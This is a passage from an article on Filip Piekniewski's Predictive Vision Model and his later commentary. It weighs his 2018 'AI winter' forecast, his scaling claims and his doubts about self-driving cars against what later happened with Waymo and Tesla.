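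The sister model offers stronger evidence that context helps, at least in a closely related design. It learned from nature documentaries, and its features were then tested by using a simple classifier to tell apart 41 objects that were not in the films. The version with feedback and sideways links did clearly better than one without them.

### A robot chases the ball

Brain Corporation was interested in robots, whose own movements change what the camera sees. Piekniewski and colleagues therefore put the ball tracker in a simulated robot, in a sunlit virtual room 4 metres square. The ball lay 50 to 100 centimetres away, and the robot had 20 seconds to bump into it. They ran 309 trials with each of several versions of the tracker. The robot succeeded more often with versions that had trained for longer, although all the training had used hand-held video of a real room.

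The 2017 talk also showed a physical robot chasing a bright green ball around the company's offices. The robot sent video over Wi-Fi to a computer running PVM, received the ball's position and steered towards it through changing light and shadow. The team reported that this worked but gave no success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that the tracker was fast and robust enough to guide a machine, though the task was much simpler than picking toys up from the floor, which Piekniewski and colleagues had in mind for a household robot.

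### The GPU version and the moving camera

Training took 10 to 30 hours per million steps on a powerful machine, so the full 95 million steps took between six weeks and four months. The code ran only on ordinary processors because PVM's feedback did not fit the standard deep learning software for graphics chips (GPUs).

Piekniewski began a GPU version of PVM in his free time after leaving Brain Corporation. Piekniewski (2017), in *PVM on the GPU (dev update)*, reported training 210 million parameters at 21 frames a second on one card. He compared this rate, 4.4 billion parameters a second, with that of a standard image network with 25 million parameters, which processes 100 to 150 images a second. The comparison is weak because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in an image, and so does far more computation per parameter. His program also still consisted of separate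 predictors, without the full PVM wiring. Brain Corporation archived the original code in July 2018.

Hylton took the model to the University of California San Diego, where he and Michael Hazoglou wrote their own GPU version. They mounted a camera on a motorised turret and had it turn towards whatever PVM predicted worst, much as people glance at something unexpected. But turning the camera changed the whole picture, which caused new errors, and the turret often swung endlessly between two points. Hazoglou and Hylton (2019), in *Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction*, solved most of this problem by using the turret's known angles to shift and rotate the current frame to match the camera's next position before each prediction. PVM then no longer had to predict the camera's movement. Trained on 50,000 frames and tested on another 50,000, the model made substantially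 smaller prediction errors, and the loops became less likely. It still failed on very fast turns because it could not predict what lay outside its field of view.

### Prediction from video since 2016

Other researchers were also pursuing prediction. In November 2016 Piekniewski commented on a lecture by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who also wanted machines to learn common sense by predicting video. LeCun had found that networks trained on squared error produce blurry frames. If a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of the two outcomes, a faint ball on each side. His remedy was adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to distinguish real frames from predicted ones, and the first is trained to produce frames that the second classifies as real.

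Piekniewski (2016), in *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, agreed about the problem but dismissed the remedy as "patching holes". He blamed the blur on predicting everything at the level of pixels, and argued that PVM avoided this because its higher levels predict compressed descriptions. But its lowest level still predicts pixels with a squared error. Hazoglou and Hylton noticed sharper features and less faded colours once they accounted for the camera's movement, so the original design evidently had the problem too.

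Some of PVM's other ideas did not require its unusual construction. *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (Lotter, Kreiman and Cox, 2016) had already described a convolutional network with connections running both up and down when Piekniewski and colleagues wrote that video predictors built on convolutional networks could not use context or feedback. The 2016 network learned to predict how a car's camera and the objects in view would move, and its internal features could also be used to estimate the car's steering angle.

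By 2026 this research had grown into a large field known as world models. These models predict how a scene will change, often in response to an action. The blogger knightnemo (2025) credits models that generate video pixel by pixel with considerable success in industry, which is hard to reconcile with Piekniewski's view that pixel prediction was a dead end for general vision. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is closer to his position because it predicts learned descriptions of missing parts of a video rather than the pixels. Meta has used it to control robot arms. LeCun still argues for such models, most recently in *World Models* (2026), a talk in Zürich. In a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discussed predictive models that could help choose medical treatments or control robots.

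LeCun was already arguing for prediction in the lecture that Piekniewski reviewed, so the resemblance between V-JEPA 2 and PVM is no sign that PVM influenced it. The two also differ on the point that mattered most to Piekniewski, because V-JEPA 2 trains by passing errors back through a large network, the method he had called "inherently unscalable" in his comments on the lecture.

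## Later jobs, the blog and the AI winter prediction

By February 2017 Piekniewski was working at Koh Young Research America, which belongs to a Korean maker of machines that inspect circuit boards. His work there gave him a standard for judging deep learning in industry. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, presented a video of a deep learning system spotting a faulty solder pad. In *AI winter*, Piekniewski (2018) found this comical, because existing machines could build a 3D reconstruction of a part in a fraction of a second and check every joint for well-defined defects. By then, in October 2018, he was writing about his inspection job in the past tense.

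His next known employer was Accel Robotics, a San Diego start-up. Piekniewski (2019) mentioned it in *AI update, late 2019*, shortly before it announced its plans. According to Tech Brew's *Accel Robotics Closes SoftBank-Led $30M Series A* (2019), the company was developing shops without cashiers, in which cameras scan the stock and sensors detect when a customer takes something from the shelf. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, Piekniewski (2021) was still writing as an Accel employee and promised news of pilot projects that the pandemic had delayed.

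Such shops suited his view of what machine learning can do. Piekniewski wrote in June 2020 that nearly any machine-learning system makes errors a few per cent of the time, so a business has to ask whether the errors average out and whether it can undo them. If a shop charges for the wrong yoghurt, a reviewer can correct the bill, and the shop can make money even if the system is right only 95% of the time. A self-driving car cannot undo a collision, and on open roads it will always meet unfamiliar situations.

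### The blog and AI risk

Piekniewski started a blog in 2016. He wanted to write about machine learning as someone who applied it to physical devices, which he called "a whole different ballpark" from running an algorithm on a dataset.

One of the first posts, "Deep nets and the brain", contains his clearest known statement on AI risk. Piekniewski noted that people were founding institutes to study the consequences of AI overtaking humanity, and that the White House had concerns too. He asked whether anyone was really close to the secret of intelligence, or whether this was hype like that of the 1950s and 1980s. He argued that image networks could misidentify pictures that would fool no human, and that they only labelled objects, whereas people and animals care more about what they can do with them. His argument is about how near such an AI was and leaves open whether it would be dangerous.

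When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of the consequences, Piekniewski observed that an outsider soon replicated it and the world "did not implode". He did worry about people trusting weak systems too much. In December 2021, in *Farcical Self-Delusion*, Piekniewski (2021) called on safety agencies to curb Tesla's tests of its driving software on public roads.

That was his last regular commentary on AI, and in July 2026 it was still at the top of the blog's list of such posts. A limited search found no blog posts after his January 2023 essay on dogma in science and no tweets from 2023 to 2026, though he may have written some.

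### The post of 28 May 2018

In *AI winter is well on its way*, Piekniewski (2018) thought enthusiasm was fading, though he granted that the main research conference was oversold and companies put AI in every press release. As evidence, he offered a count of Ng's tweets, which fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.67 in 2017 and 0.26 in 2018 up to 24 May.

The count is very weak evidence. It dipped to 0.32 tweets a day in 2015, just before Ng's busiest year, and the figure for 2018 amounts to about 38 tweets by one man. Piekniewski also pointed out that Yann LeCun had stepped down as head of research at Facebook to become its chief AI scientist, and that prominent researchers were courting governments for grants. He inferred that big companies were losing interest, though he called all this early signs, "just the body language". That inference was wrong, as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta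 each spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres in 2025, largely for AI.

He declined to say when the winter would come, comparing it to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. He did suggest "perhaps sooner rather than later". In October he added that hype is a "lagging indicator", so growing excitement did not count against him. His forecast was very hard to refute because it had no date and was compatible with a boom. But he did name a cause, predicting that the collapse of self-driving cars would bring down the rest of deep learning. In May 2021 Piekniewski admitted that this was taking longer than he had anticipated, and in December 2021 he repeated the forecast. Eight years after the post, no winter had come. A slump now would do little to vindicate him, because the field has grown enormously since he wrote.

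By October 2018 the post had nearly 250,000 views by Piekniewski's own count. Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC had picked it up, and readers had argued over it on Hacker News and Reddit. Piekniewski thought its popularity almost proved that something was going on behind the scenes, but it was better evidence that many people already had doubts and had seen few insiders voice them so bluntly.

### Did deep learning stop scaling?

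The post's main technical claim was that deep learning does not scale. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and set off the boom, had about 60 million parameters, or adjustable weights. Piekniewski asked whether newer models, if they had 1,000 times as many, were also 1,000 times as capable, or even 100 times.

He based his answer on an OpenAI chart of the computing power used to train well-known models. Image classifiers had more or less stopped improving by the time they used 100 times as much as AlexNet. The largest amounts had gone into programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which produce their own training data by playing simulated games. He concluded that more computing power helps little without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

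In November 2019 Piekniewski supported the claim with figures. He wrote that the computing power available to AI was doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year and 10,000-fold since 2015, yet accuracy on ImageNet had barely improved. The comparison is misleading because the growth figure describes the largest training runs of any kind, and those were not for image classifiers. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so a test that networks have nearly mastered leaves little room for improvement. He conceded in passing that ImageNet was probably not the best measure. Seven months later he told researchers to forget about benchmarks because the visual ones were largely saturated and no longer gave a useful signal.

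Text supplied the missing data. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so almost any web page can serve as training material without labels. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and Piekniewski dismissed it as a "gibberish manufacturing machine". Its successor GPT-3, from May 2020, had much the same design but 175 billion parameters, and it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. In his May 2021 update, Piekniewski did not mention GPT-3 and described the hype as "deflating pretty strongly". Still larger models, trained with far more computing power, now write working software and have settled mathematical questions open for decades.

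The claim that scaling had stopped producing gains was wrong, and it was his most damaging error, because a field that keeps getting returns on its spending is unlikely to enter a winter. He was right on a narrower point, since these results required a different architecture, the transformer, and the new source of data, rather than just a larger AlexNet. He also predicted that electricity would become a problem because the energy efficiency of chips was improving more slowly, and he expected the cost of power to end the boom. Power did become a serious constraint, but companies kept building bigger data centres.

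Other technical forecasts dated quickly. In October 2018 he mentioned that AI had not solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* when he last checked. Within days he had to add that OpenAI had done it, by rewarding its program for avoiding predictable states, which he welcomed as a sign that prediction matters. He was also "pretty certain" that "software 2.0", the idea of training programs instead of writing them, would meet the same fate as the expert systems of the 1980s, but today's language models are programs of this kind.

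### Cars, crashes and Waymo

Piekniewski had better evidence for his doubts about self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in California must report disengagements, which occur when a car returns control to its human driver. In the reports for 2017, Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without one. Nvidia had promoted end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Piekniewski agreed with skipping verbal categories but thought this approach gave the network too little to learn from. A camera frame contains perhaps a million numbers, while the answer may be a single steering angle, so a network can easily learn accidental patterns. He proposed that the network should predict everything it perceives as well as the action, and offered the Predictive Vision Model as a first step.

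Disengagements are a poor measure of safety, as Piekniewski warned when he plotted the figures again in 2020. Companies can game them or report too many. He used them because they were the only official numbers available.

Piekniewski saw the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018 as the heaviest blow. The car's software had spent seconds trying to classify her as a person, a bicycle or a vehicle, when it only had to avoid hitting her. He argued that human drivers swerve first and identify the obstacle afterwards. In 2019 he reported that investigators had found the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This finding supports his point about classification, but it also suggests that Uber's engineering was bad, which makes the crash weaker evidence of the limits of deep learning in general.

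Critics objected that he had left out Waymo, Google's former self-driving project and the clear leader. Piekniewski replied that he had covered it in other posts, and cited a press report that its cars in Phoenix had trouble turning left and merging onto freeways. He wrote that Waymo was probably the most advanced but nowhere near serious deployment. This was a fair judgement of the next year or two. In the summer of 2019 he went to see the cars in a suburb with wide streets and few pedestrians, which were close to ideal conditions, and thought they looked like lost sheep. Waymo opened its driverless service there to the general public in October 2020.

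His longer-term expectations were also low. In May 2021 he wrote that Waymo could not expand beyond a few suburbs, because its cars needed precise maps, good weather, clean sensors and a lot of maintenance. By that December he had come to expect that the cars would be safe but useless. They would stop at anything challenging, and people would learn to exploit their caution.

### Why more data may not help

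Piekniewski's comments on individual companies rested on a general argument about rare events. In the December 2021 post he imagined a toy revolver with six chambers. Five win the player a dollar and the sixth costs two dollars, so each pull of the trigger earns 50 cents on average and everyone would play. If the sixth chamber held a real bullet, the odds would be the same, but hardly anyone would play, even if the gun had a million chambers. He compared Tesla's volunteer testers to people who each have their own revolver and don't hear the others go off.

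The comparison shows why a long run of uneventful drives proves so little. It is an incomplete case against automated driving, because human drivers kill people too, so both options carry a risk of death. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites a 2016 paper on how hard it is to compare the two. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death (e^−3 ≈ 0.05), so it takes about that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that the fleet is safer.

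In August 2022 Piekniewski set out the statistics in a Twitter thread, which the blog New Savanna reproduced. If values follow a bell curve, the average of a sample settles quickly as the sample grows. If they follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common, the average settles slowly, and for some such distributions it never settles. He supposed that the "corner cases" of driving, unusual situations that engineers did not plan for, are fat-tailed. If so, the next one will almost certainly differ from all those in the training data, however many there are, and the usual call for more data is "dead on arrival".

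An invented example with four groups of odd events shows how this could happen. Each group as a whole produces one event per 1,000 miles, but each successive group has ten times as many kinds of event, and each kind is ten times rarer.

| Group | Kinds of event | Each kind occurs once in | Kinds unseen after 1 million miles | Kinds unseen after 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10,000 miles | almost none | almost none |
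| B | 100 | 100,000 miles | almost none | almost none |
| C | 1,000 | 1 million miles | 37% | almost none |
| D | 10,000 | 10 million miles | 90% | 37% |

If only groups A and B existed, a million miles of data would be plenty, because a car would then meet an unfamiliar kind of event about once in 22 million miles. With all four groups and the same amount of data, it meets one every 790 miles. Ten times as much data increases the interval to only 2,700 miles. If there is a fifth group, with 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, the interval after 10 million miles of data is again 790 miles.

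The argument depends on the example's assumption that a car fails at every kind of event it has not seen before. Piekniewski recognised that people do not fail in this way. He wrote that they work out how the world produces surprises, so they can understand corner cases that look different through a common mechanism. Someone who has never seen a sofa slide off a lorry still knows how loose furniture behaves. Piekniewski thought that AI had barely begun to do this and that networks trained to predict the next state were probably the right direction. But only empirical evidence, not the mathematics of sampling, can show whether large networks learn such mechanisms from large amounts of data.

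He had also partly answered this argument himself in his comments on the Uber crash. A car can brake for the sofa without identifying it. Thousands of rare events may call for the same few responses, and lidar, which measures distances with light, detects an obstacle whether or not the software can identify it. The problem he described is still real. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the simpler example of a car that encounters rain after its makers collected data only on sunny days, and it treats such gaps as "a problem that is never going away". This supports permanent caution, a weaker conclusion than his claim that training on known corner cases is "doomed to fail".

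### Driverless taxis and Tesla by 2026

Waymo is the main evidence against him. In 2019 he wrote that without a scientific breakthrough self-driving cars might remain a pipe dream for decades, except for slow services in small areas such as a university campus. Waymo now sells rides without a driver in several large American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles, in ordinary traffic and on some freeways. It reports far fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. It still operates only in areas it has mapped, and its cars can get stuck much as he predicted. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the street and Waymo suspended the service.

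He was right about most of Waymo's competitors. Uber and Lyft had given up their self-driving units by 2021, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

His record on Tesla is better still. Elon Musk had promised a drive across the United States without human help by the end of 2017 and, in 2019, a million robotaxis by the end of 2020, but neither happened. Piekniewski correctly predicted in November 2019 that there would be no fully autonomous Teslas in 2020 and most likely none until at least 2024. He also did not expect anything really usable by 2025, even with a breakthrough. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee supervising in each car.

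The system that Tesla sells to owners still has "Supervised" in its name. Tesla reports in its *Article 39* dashboard, part of its case for approval in Europe, that the system is at least as safe as manual driving on various measures, including collision rates. These are Tesla's own figures, and they cover the software and an attentive human together, so they do not show how safely the car would drive alone. But a commentator at AGI Friday considers version 14 much improved in cars built since mid-2023, and notes that even the Dawn Project, a group that campaigns against Tesla, has been unable to make it run anyone down. In 2021 Piekniewski had called Tesla's method of retraining its networks on each new failure "essentially doomed". Tesla has got much further with it than he expected, though years later than Musk promised.

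In May 2021 Piekniewski wrote that drivers would keep their jobs for the foreseeable future, but that there was a high chance of "getting rid of the cashier profession". The prediction about cashiers, his one forecast that was optimistic about the technology, has not come true so far. Amazon, the best-known developer of cashierless shops, removed the technology from its Fresh supermarkets in the United States in 2024, and shops still employ millions of cashiers. Cashierless shops are possible because a mistaken bill can be corrected, but a shop also has to save more on cashiers than it spends on cameras, sensors and people to check the system's work.
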